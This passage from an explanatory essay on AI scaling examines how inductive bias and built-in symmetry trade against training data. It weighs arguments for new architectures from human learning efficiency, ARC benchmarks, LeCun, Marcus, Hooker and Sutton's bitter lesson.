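Automated research could also produce only a temporary burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves only one of two necessary steps. If each step takes half the compute, eliminating the compute for one only doubles overall efficiency. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a trained model more efficient to run, and less where checking takes a lot, such as designing new architectures.

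## Inductive bias and how it trades against data

The case for new architectures depends on the argument's fourth premise, that a model with stronger built-in assumptions learns more from each example. This holds only when the assumptions suit the task, and even then the advantage can disappear as the amount of data grows.

### Why a learner needs assumptions

An inductive bias is the set of assumptions a learner uses to predict outputs for inputs it has not seen. Strictly, it is the set of assumptions needed, together with the training data, to deduce the learner's predictions. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that no learner can generalise without one.

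Suppose each input is three binary digits and the output is 0 or 1. There are eight possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for assigning outputs. A learner sees that 000 and 011 both give 0. Of the 256 rules, 64 fit both examples. For each of the six other inputs, half of those rules give 1 and half give 0, so the examples provide no reason to prefer either answer. The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this result to show that every learner does equally well on unseen inputs, averaged over all possible rules.

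Now suppose the learner assumes that the output copies or reverses one of the three digits, which leaves only six rules. The first example rules out the three reversals, and the second rules out copying the second or third digit. The learner concludes that the output copies the first digit and can now predict the output for every other input.

The strength of an assumption is how many rules it excludes before the learner sees any data, in this case 250 out of 256. An assumption is correct if the true rule is among those it keeps. A strong assumption can be wrong. Suppose the true rule is parity, which gives 1 when the number of ones is odd. The two examples are the same as before, so the learner again concludes that the output copies the first digit. It then gets only two of the other six inputs right, fewer than the three it would average by guessing. A different learner might assume that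 the output is the parity of some subset of the digits. That leaves eight rules, so the assumption is almost as strong, but it is correct, and three well-chosen examples are enough to identify the rule.

Neural networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that a network with more parameters than data can fit its training set exactly in infinitely many ways that give different outputs on other inputs. The architecture, the optimiser, the initial parameter values and the rule for when to stop training determine which solution the network reaches, and none of these comes from the data. *Exactness at Inference* argues that neural networks therefore depend on assumptions just as hand-designed systems do, but that people can read and dispute the hand-designed assumptions more easily. This is its reply to critics, who sometimes object that hand-designed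 assumptions sneak in the answer while neural networks learn from data alone.

### Where the assumptions are

| Part of the system | Example of an assumption |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A convolutional network applies the same small filter across a whole image, as if nearby pixels belong together and a pattern means the same thing everywhere |
| Training objective | A penalty discourages inconsistent answers to rotated copies of an input |
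| Optimiser | The training procedure favours some of the solutions that fit the data |
| Data augmentation | Developers add shifted or rotated copies of each example, with the answer adjusted to match |
| Tokenizer | The model receives a long number as chunks of several digits, which hides the digits it would need to add |

Developers can often build the same assumption into either the architecture or the training objective. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trains an ordinary transformer to predict the energies and forces in molecules, and uses the training objective to teach it how predictions should change when a molecule rotates. The optimiser also matters. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) finds the same family of scaling laws across several architectures, but with exponents that depend on details such as the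 training algorithm and regularisation.

Transformers also have inductive biases. A transformer applies the same operations at every position, which builds in the assumption that a pattern works the same way wherever it appears in a passage. Attention by itself treats tokens as an unordered set, so designers have to add information about position. A language model also predicts each token only from earlier ones.

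Transformers also seem to prefer simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compared them with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks without attention, on artificial data containing five weak clues and one perfect clue. The clues were based on parity, and the perfect one was more complex in each successive dataset. With little data, nearly all the MLPs overfitted and generalised poorly. But when the perfect clue was very complex, the transformer never learned it, however much data it had. A preference for simplicity therefore helps when the true rule is simple and can hurt when it is not. Large networks are commonly said to generalise because they can fit anything but prefer simple solutions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly points out that this explanation assumes simple solutions are better.

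### What a symmetry saves

A symmetry is a change that leaves the answer the same or alters it in a predictable way. For example, a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of a photograph. A strip of eight squares, each black or white, has 256 possible patterns. If each pattern has a label, a learner that memorises labels needs to see all 256. Suppose, though, that shifting a pattern never changes its label, with squares that fall off one end reappearing at the other. The patterns then form 36 groups, and a learner with this symmetry built in needs only one example from each. That is about a sevenfold reduction, slightly less than the number of shifts, because some patterns, such as the all-black strip, look the same after a shift.

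A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in a symmetry group. For example, if an equivariant network predicts forces, rotating its input rotates the predicted forces too. Theory predicts that if the group has n transformations, an equivariant network could need up to n times fewer examples.

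*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested this prediction on an artificial task with an adjustable symmetry. In theory, doubling the number of transformations should halve the data an equivariant model needs relative to an unconstrained one, a value of 1 on the paper's scale. The estimate was 1.28, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 2.05, but a more cautious interval of −0.63 to 1.72 included zero, which would mean no saving. The estimator was also chosen after the experiment. The clearer result was that building in the wrong symmetry, an equally strong assumption, made learning harder.

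### A constant factor or a better exponent

This kind of saving divides the amount of data needed by a fixed number, which lowers the loss curve without changing its slope. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.366, a model that needs a tenth as much text has a 57 per cent lower data penalty at every scale. If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, that saving offsets about 2.6 years of growth.

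In the theory of Zou and colleagues, rare patterns limit progress, and whether a model must see each pattern once or several times to learn it changes only the constant in the scaling law. An assumption that lets a model learn each pattern from fewer examples would therefore lower its loss for a given amount of data, but the loss would not fall faster as data grows.

A better exponent matters more as data increases. Suppose two models have the same data penalty at 1 trillion tokens, one with an exponent of 0.366 and the other with 0.5. At 300 trillion tokens, Epoch AI's central estimate of the usable stock, the second model's penalty would be less than half the first's.

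The exponents can also favour the model with weaker assumptions, which then overtakes the more structured model at an amount of data called the crossover point. Suppose the structured model starts with half the flexible model's reducible loss, but the flexible model's exponent is higher by g. If data is the limiting factor, the flexible model catches up once the data has grown by a factor of 2^(1/g).

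| Flexible model's advantage in exponent | Growth in data needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 1 million-fold |
| 0.1 | About 1,000-fold |
| 0.2 | 32-fold |
| None | Never |

A small error in measuring the exponents can therefore move the crossover by several orders of magnitude.

### When an assumption is slightly wrong

A crossover can also come from an assumption that is useful but not quite true. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) gives an exact formula for a simple regression, which works like estimating an unknown number from n noisy measurements. The learner starts with a guess, called a prior. Let δ be the error in the guess, τ the uncertainty the learner attaches to it, and σ the typical noise in one measurement. If δ² is at most 2τ², starting from the guess is better on average at every n. Otherwise, it is better only up to

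n\* = σ² / (δ² − 2τ²)

The table shows the average squared error when the noise is 10 and the guess is off by 3. It compares a learner that uses no guess with three that trust the same wrong guess to different degrees.

| Measurements | No guess | Fixed guess (τ = 0) | Confident guess (τ = 1) | Cautious guess (τ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 9 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| 14 | 7.1 | 9 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
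| 1,000 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.099 |

The fixed guess works like an assumption that the architecture strictly enforces. It helps when data is very scarce, but its error stays at 9 however much data is added. The confident guess becomes worse than no guess after about 14 measurements, although the gap shrinks as data accumulates. The cautious guess never does worse than starting from nothing, and its advantage fades with more data. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) finds a similar effect in image reconstruction, where very different priors produce nearly the same picture once the measurements are informative enough. Designers can therefore reduce the risk of a wrong assumption by building it in as a preference that data can override.

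### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The best-known crossover comes from image recognition. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into small square patches and fed them as tokens to a nearly standard transformer. They compared this Vision Transformer (ViT) with ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. Every layer of a ResNet has locality, the image's two-dimensional layout and shift symmetry built in, while the ViT had to learn almost all of this from data.

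When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. To find how much data ViTs needed to overtake ResNets, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both on random subsets of a private Google dataset with 303 million images. A small ViT did much worse than a comparable ResNet on 9 million images but better on 90 million or more. Pretrained on the full dataset, the largest ViT reached 88.55 per cent on ImageNet, against 87.54 per cent for the best earlier ResNet trained on the same data, and used about a quarter as much compute. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". The ViT also learned the row and column structure of images from the data.

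Later work weakened that conclusion. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) redesigned convolutional networks and found that they matched or beat similarly sized Swin Transformers after pretraining on a large dataset. Swin Transformers process images in local windows, however, so they have some of the convolutional bias too. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues worked at a larger scale, pretraining convolutional networks on about 4 billion images with up to 110,000 core-hours of compute on Google's chips. Their networks matched the published results of ViTs trained with similar compute, and the best reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.

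The 2020 crossover was therefore specific to two designs and their training recipes. The assumptions behind convolution are close to true for photographs, so they need not become a handicap when data is plentiful. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) finds a milder version of the trade-off when comparing artificial networks with activity in the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Convolutional networks matched this activity fairly well even before training. Networks with weaker biases needed more data to catch up, and large datasets eventually reduced the differences.

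### Ten architectures for language

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 language models from ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They fitted a line to each architecture's results against compute per pass through the network. A higher slope means the architecture gained more from being larger.

| Architecture | Main change from the standard transformer | Slope in pretraining | Slope on later language tasks |
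|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer | Reuses the same layer repeatedly | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Evolved Transformer | Mixes convolution with attention, in a design found by automated search | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolution | Replaces attention with local filters | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | Replaces attention in the part that reads the input with fixed mixing of tokens | 0.32 | −0.03 |
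| Performer | Approximates attention more cheaply | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ALBERT | Shares parameters across all layers | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The standard transformer had the best scaling slope overall, though the Evolved Transformer had a slightly lower loss at the smallest size, 2.45 against 2.47. At the largest size, the Evolved Transformer's loss was 1.55 against the standard transformer's 1.49, although it used 12 per cent more compute. Lightweight convolution stalled near the top of its range. Almost doubling its compute lowered the loss only from 1.76 to 1.75, while a similar increase took the standard transformer from 1.61 to 1.49. Its local filters build in the assumption that nearby words matter most, which is often true of language but fails when a sentence depends on something much earlier.

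These results show that architecture can change the slope, but most of the changes made it worse. They are weaker evidence about the value of true assumptions, because designs such as Performer and ALBERT aimed to save compute or parameters and did not encode knowledge of language. Tay and colleagues also trained every model for the same number of steps, so larger models did not get more text. The slopes therefore do not measure how well each architecture uses additional data.

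*The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to that question, although it added assumptions about the task without changing the architecture. It tested language models on writing kernels, which are low-level routines that have to run fast. For a general 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the added assumptions raised the share of correct kernels from 2 to 12 per cent. For the version with further training on code, the share rose only from 22 to 23 per cent, and a measure of speed got worse. This fits the idea that data gradually replaces assumptions. But the two models may differ in more than the amount of code they had seen, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of data.

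### Rotation and the physics of atoms

Physics offers cleaner tests, because researchers know some of its symmetries exactly. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how solid objects move and collide. They compared a standard transformer with a network that was as similar as possible but had the symmetries of space built in, so that rotating, shifting or reflecting a scene did the same to the prediction.

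Across compute budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant model's error was about half the standard model's. Given its scaling exponent, the standard model would need roughly 13 times as much compute to match the equivariant model. The compute exponents were 0.236 for the equivariant model and 0.268 for the standard one, a difference within their uncertainty, so the gain looks like a constant factor. If these exponents were exact, the two curves would cross at around 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times beyond the largest experiment, but slightly different estimates would remove the crossover.

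Models with almost the same compute exponents can differ greatly in how they use data. The equivariant model's data exponent was 0.734, against 0.379 for the standard transformer, but its parameter exponent was much lower, and the two differences roughly cancelled out in the compute exponent. The built-in symmetry helped considerably when data was scarce, but a standard transformer trained on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the data caught up after thousands of passes. The compute comparison counts theoretical operations, and models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time.

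Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger result on a different task. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular samples to predict energies and the forces on atoms. The last column of the table is calculated from the compute exponents.

| Network | What it has built in | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
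|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotation symmetry | 0.31 | 0.142 | About 130 times |
| EGNN | Rotation symmetry, with directions as vectors | 0.39 | 0.173 | About 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.255 | About 15 times |
| eSEN | Rotation symmetry, with finer descriptions of direction | 0.75 | 0.403 | About 6 times |

Here the advantage of built-in structure grows with scale, the reverse of the usual crossover. On the fitted curves, eSEN starts behind GemNet-OC and overtakes it at about 10¹⁶ operations. This contradicts a common reading of the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods overtake hand-built knowledge as computing power grows. Neither adding rotated copies of the data nor penalizing broken symmetry during training raised the unconstrained network's compute exponent. Equivariant networks ran less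 efficiently on the chips, but the differences in slope remained when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time in GPU-hours.

Symmetry alone probably does not explain these slopes. Sharma and Kaplan's theory ties the exponent to the number of independent ways the data can vary. A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and fixing its rotation removes only three of them, so the exponent should rise by about 5 per cent, but the measured compute exponent nearly tripled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that eSEN's exponent improved when they gave it finer descriptions of direction, even though the coarser version already respected the symmetry by design. Some of the gain may therefore come from describing geometry in more detail. The experiments used only models that fit on a single GPU, and they left out standard transformers because their training was unstable.

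### The choice in practice

Other developers have also dropped built-in symmetry, as in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*. Brehmer and colleagues report that the team behind AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, found no benefit from equivariant architectures and used a non-equivariant one with augmented data. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) reports that unconstrained models are gaining ground in atomic simulation, though they may need longer training to learn the symmetry that an equivariant model has by design. It measures how well each layer has learned the symmetry, so that designers can keep the assumptions that help and drop the rest.

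Convenience explains part of this choice. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that the main bottleneck in large industrial projects is often the time people spend developing and debugging models, so a simpler network can be the better choice even if it needs more compute. The tutorial also cites some recent work suggesting that enforcing exact symmetry may hinder scaling as data grows. Other work it cites finds that performance improves faster with more data when symmetry is built in, while augmentation gives better accuracy when data is scarce.

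Augmentation works best when developers can list every change that matters. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), an ordinary network matched an equivariant one on the task when training covered all orientations, although its predictions never became exactly symmetrical. When training covers only some orientations, as often happens in practice, an equivariant network automatically extends the pattern to the rest, but nothing in an ordinary network's design does this.

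### If data stops growing before the crossover

The choice between structure and data therefore depends on how much data is available. With 90 million images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had good reason to switch from ResNets, but they would have had good reason to keep using them if they had only 9 million.

The same calculation applies to text. Suppose a structured language model has half a transformer's data penalty at 1 trillion tokens, but a lower exponent, and both models have enough parameters. If the usable stock is 300 trillion tokens, the transformer can catch up before the text runs out only if its exponent is at least 0.12 higher. If the transformer's exponent is 0.366, the corrected Chinchilla value, the structured model would stay ahead as long as its exponent was above about 0.24. If developers could use all of the roughly 3,100 trillion tokens that Epoch estimates the whole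 web holds, the structured model would need an exponent above about 0.28. New text, or synthetic text that worked as well, would raise the required exponent further.

So if data stops growing before it reaches the crossover, a model with stronger assumptions performs better, provided the assumptions are true and do not require too much compute. The transformer could still close the gap if developers could teach it the same assumptions through its training data, as augmentation does for rotation. Rotation suits this approach unusually well because physics guarantees the symmetry and a program can generate the rotated copies. Few assumptions about language are as certain or as easy to turn into extra examples.

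## The case for building in more structure, and the replies

No known assumption about language is as dependable as rotational symmetry is in physics, so the case for building more structure into language models rests on less direct evidence. The best-known evidence is that children learn language from much less of it than models do.

### People learn from far fewer words

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Frank (2023) estimated how much language people take in by different ages. He put the upper limit for speech at about a million words a month and the lower limit, for children who hear little talk, at about a tenth of that. The table compares his totals with the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.

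| Learner | Words heard or read | Llama 3's training text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 2.5 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 250,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who also reads two or three books a week | 400 million | 38,000 |

A token is a little shorter than a word on average, so the true multiples are about a quarter lower.

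1. People learn to speak, and to reason about unfamiliar tasks, from at most a few hundred million words.
2. A language model trained on that much text cannot do the same.
3. The difference comes from structure that people have and models lack.

Therefore a model with similar structure would need far less text.

Premise 2 was a fair description of models in 2023. Frank wrote that models trained on about as much text as a person encounters produced incoherent output and could not pick up a new task from a prompt. TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, was a partial exception, because small models trained on it learned to write surprisingly well. But a large language model had written the stories, so the small models benefited indirectly from its much larger training set. Frank also warned that researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of guidance and give models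 hard ones. He expected a gap between humans and models to remain even under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests that models take.

The main dispute is over premise 3. One reply is that evolution trained the human mind long before a child hears any language. But the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store at most about 750 megabytes, whereas a network of 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on anything like a trained network. It must have passed on something compact, such as the brain's layout and learning rules, which is inductive bias. So the reply explains the gap but also supports the case for structure. That structure may be hard to find, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years and researchers still disagree about what infants start with. Some think infants have innate knowledge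 of objects, agents and events, while others think they have only constraints that make such knowledge quick to learn.

Another reply is that children receive far more data than a count of the words they hear would include. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 115 terabytes, about twice the size of Llama 3's training text. Much of this visual data is repetitive. Sight also cannot be essential to language, because children born blind still learn to talk, though they do have touch, hearing and other people.

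Frank's last explanation is that children learn through conversation with adults, who simplify their speech and respond to what the child does. A language researcher writing for the CoLa Reading Group (2023) doubts that this accounts for much of the gap. The researcher argues that interaction helps children absorb what they hear, but language models already absorb their text well. If the senses or conversation turn out to matter most, the remedy would be different training data, and the transformer could stay as it is.

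How much people's learning efficiency matters depends on how much text is available. Epoch AI's central estimate is 300 trillion usable tokens, about as much language as 750,000 well-read twenty-year-olds have encountered combined. A model that learned from text as efficiently as they do would not run short of it.

### Generalising beyond the training data

François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, the experience it needed and how different the new tasks were. This definition supports an argument against relying on scaling.

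1. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a system can acquire any one skill with enough practice.
2. Language models do well on tasks close to their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones.
3. Scaling extends what the training data covers but does not make a model better at generalising from it.

Therefore further progress needs new ideas.

Sutskever argued similarly in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice, when another does nearly as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. A year earlier he had told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl (2024) replied in *Is AI progress slowing down?*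 that it was too early to declare model scaling dead, and the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 supports them. But Sutskever himself expected current methods to keep improving for some time before they petered out, so the record to late 2026 does not refute his forecast.

ARC Prize runs tests designed around Chollet's definition. A task in its ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues argued in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the reasoning of AI models was still limited by what their training had covered. The best entry in the 2025 open contest scored 24.03 per cent. It relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and adjusted its parameters to each task during the test. The runner-up, at 16.53 per cent, had more structure built in, using a model designed for two-dimensional grids. The two entries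 differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of that design.

One year later the test was close to saturated. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four contest teams passed 85 per cent and the winner reached 91.25 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November. The contest winners share their code, and Faisal credits their gains to symbolic reasoning and to methods that adapt a model during the test. So there were new ideas, but most concerned how models are trained and used rather than their architecture.

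ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games, but The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1 per cent at launch.

Scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for all developers' models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises old material when the record gets too long. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Faisal. ARC Prize does not say which harness produced Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, but Faisal's lower figure is from the Standard harness.

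| Model | Released (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, more than the 32.5-point gap between it and Claude Opus 5 under the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public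 games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize's Standard scores are the better guide to how models compare, while its Provider Adapter scores are closer to how people use them.

These results seriously weaken premise 2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. Using the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than models even after models could finish the games.

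Premise 3 is harder to test. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so doing well on one set of unfamiliar puzzles did not prepare it for the next, though the Standard harness explains part of the drop. Chollet's definition also takes earlier experience into account, and Astra had learned from a vast amount of text before it played any of the games. Developers can also generate practice games, as the 2025 contest winner did with puzzles, which would make their training data more like the test. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear endings, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will require ideas that nobody has had before.

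### The wrong objective, or missing symbols

LeCun objects to next-token prediction itself. His case has three premises.

1. A model that writes one token at a time has some chance of going wrong at each token and cannot take a mistake back, so long answers almost always fail.
2. Text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world.
3. Predicting every detail of video is hopeless, because too many futures are possible.

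Therefore models should learn mainly from sensory data such as video and predict an abstract summary of what comes next that leaves out unpredictable details. LeCun calls this design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

The first premise is that errors compound from token to token, as they do over the steps of a long task. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the answer, a 10,000-token answer succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models can notice an error and correct it in later tokens, so the assumption that mistakes are final does not hold for them. If a model repaired 99 per cent of its errors, the 10,000-token answer would succeed 90 per cent of the time. The steep growth in METR's time horizons shows that errors have not accumulated as LeCun's argument implies.

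LeCun illustrated the second premise in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. GPT-4, released fourteen months later, could easily answer such questions. The interview became famous, so the example may have entered the training data, but models also handle many variations on it. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than LeCun supposed. His argument is stronger for robots, which need to control movement and not only describe it.

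It is too early to judge his other forecast. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model in three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build an alternative at his own company.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argues that reliable reasoning needs rules that hold for any value of a variable, such as "x + 0 = x". He says neural networks learn only approximations of these rules, which fail on inputs unlike their training examples. He concludes that developers should combine neural networks with symbolic systems such as logic and databases.

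His forecasts have a mixed record. In a March 2022 *Nautilus* essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he warned that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding. The largest advances in language models came afterwards, but he was right that much bigger models would still be unreliable and invent facts. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would end with seven to ten models at GPT-4's level and no massive advance. That was nearly right for pretraining, but o1 appeared in September and began the rapid gains from reasoning.

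Marcus has also claimed support from models' use of symbols. In July 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 vindicated the hybrid approach because both did better when they could run code. Models have also used symbols to play the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planned moves. With access to a code interpreter, it wrote a maze solver for one game and added programs to handle combat and moving guards. Claude Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A small open model from Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3 by treating each game as a programming problem and running Python as it played.

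So symbols do help, as Marcus said they would. But Astra's network wrote the maze solver itself and ran it on an ordinary computer, so the solver didn't have to be built into the architecture. If models can keep doing this, they can get the benefits of symbolic machinery without a new network design, and Marcus's argument then supports giving models good tools.

### Small models that beat large ones

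Sara Hooker, who led AI research at the Canadian company Cohere, bases her argument on cost. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Her premises are as follows.

1. Small models now regularly outperform much larger ones.
2. Better methods, more than extra compute, explain why.
3. The cost of scaling rises much faster than its benefits.

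Therefore developers should put their effort elsewhere.

Hooker's examples include Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models. Hooker has a stake in the conclusion because she has founded a start-up that is betting on it, according to TechCrunch's *Why Cohere’s ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race*.

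Scaling, however, means adding data as well as parameters. The next table gives the training compute for three of these models, calculated at six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
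| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Llama 3 8B took nearly twice as much compute to train as BLOOM, so its small size does not mean that Meta scaled less. Falcon is a better example for Hooker, because it used five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B and still performed worse. Llama 3 8B was trained on 41 times as much text as BLOOM and four times as much as Falcon, so a shortage of text would still affect small models of this kind.

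Comparisons across years also mix the effect of size with the effect of better methods. Within one generation, the larger model usually performs better, as Llama 3 70B does compared with Llama 3 8B. Developers can apply each new method to large models as well as small ones, so the gains from better methods and more compute add to each other.

Premise 3 is the strongest part of the case. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for each level of quality to about a third without changing how steeply that compute rises from one level to the next. But a threefold saving every year would offset the 50-fold increase in compute that halves the reducible loss in about three and a half years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 also support Hooker's argument, since they improved a great deal without record-sized runs. OpenAI's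 falling loss is evidence against it, because the company credits the fall partly to compute.

Even if all three premises hold, they do not favour built-in structure. The better methods behind small models include cleaner data, training on the output of larger models, and more post-training, and none of these adds an assumption about language to the architecture.

### What the bitter lesson forbids and allows

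The standard reply to all these arguments is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first but later held progress back, and general methods that could use more computation overtook those systems. He argued that this happened because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed.

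Sutton's lesson rules out building in the contents of minds, such as ways of thinking about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. It allows general methods that keep improving as computation grows, and Sutton names two, search and learning. Systems may still end up with detailed knowledge of the world, but he writes that the search for good approximations to the world's complexity "should be by our methods, not by us". Designing a better optimiser would therefore be allowed, while designing a grammar module by hand would not.

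The boundary is less clear than this suggests. Sutton cites modern vision networks as a success for the lesson because they use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But convolution builds in shift symmetry, and symmetries are on his list of things to leave out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *A Better Lesson*, published a week after Sutton's essay, that people designed convolution so that networks would not have to learn this symmetry, and that the networks therefore still relied partly on human ingenuity. The molecular networks of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh are a harder case for Sutton, because the advantage of built-in structure grew with scale.

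Sutton is not sure that language models are the lesson's greatest success, even though they replaced decades of hand-built linguistics with learning and computation. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge through their training text, and can scale only as far as the internet's supply of it. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method built on human knowledge being overtaken. He also objected that a language model learns what a person would say, while an agent needs to learn what will happen if it acts.

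Whether language models follow Sutton's lesson depends partly on whether human text counts as built-in knowledge. On a narrow reading they do, because nobody designs what they learn from text into their architecture. But Sutton also wants agents that can discover as people can, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a pretrained model contains a lot of what people have discovered.

Go illustrates what Sutton has in mind. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone and beat it 100 games to none. Developers of language models have moved partly in this direction by adding reinforcement learning, but they still start from human text. Go is unusually suited to learning from experience because a computer can simulate millions of games exactly and tell who won, whereas no such simulator exists for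 most of what people want from a language model.

### A more data-efficient general method

A method that learned more from each token would not violate Sutton's lesson if it were general and kept improving with more computation. Sutton objects to one way of gaining efficiency, which is to build designers' knowledge of a domain into the system. His argument also relies on cheap computation and does not consider what happens when computation grows but data does not. His examples don't cover that case either, because chess programs needed no training data, Go programs generated their own, and speech and vision systems gained larger datasets over time.

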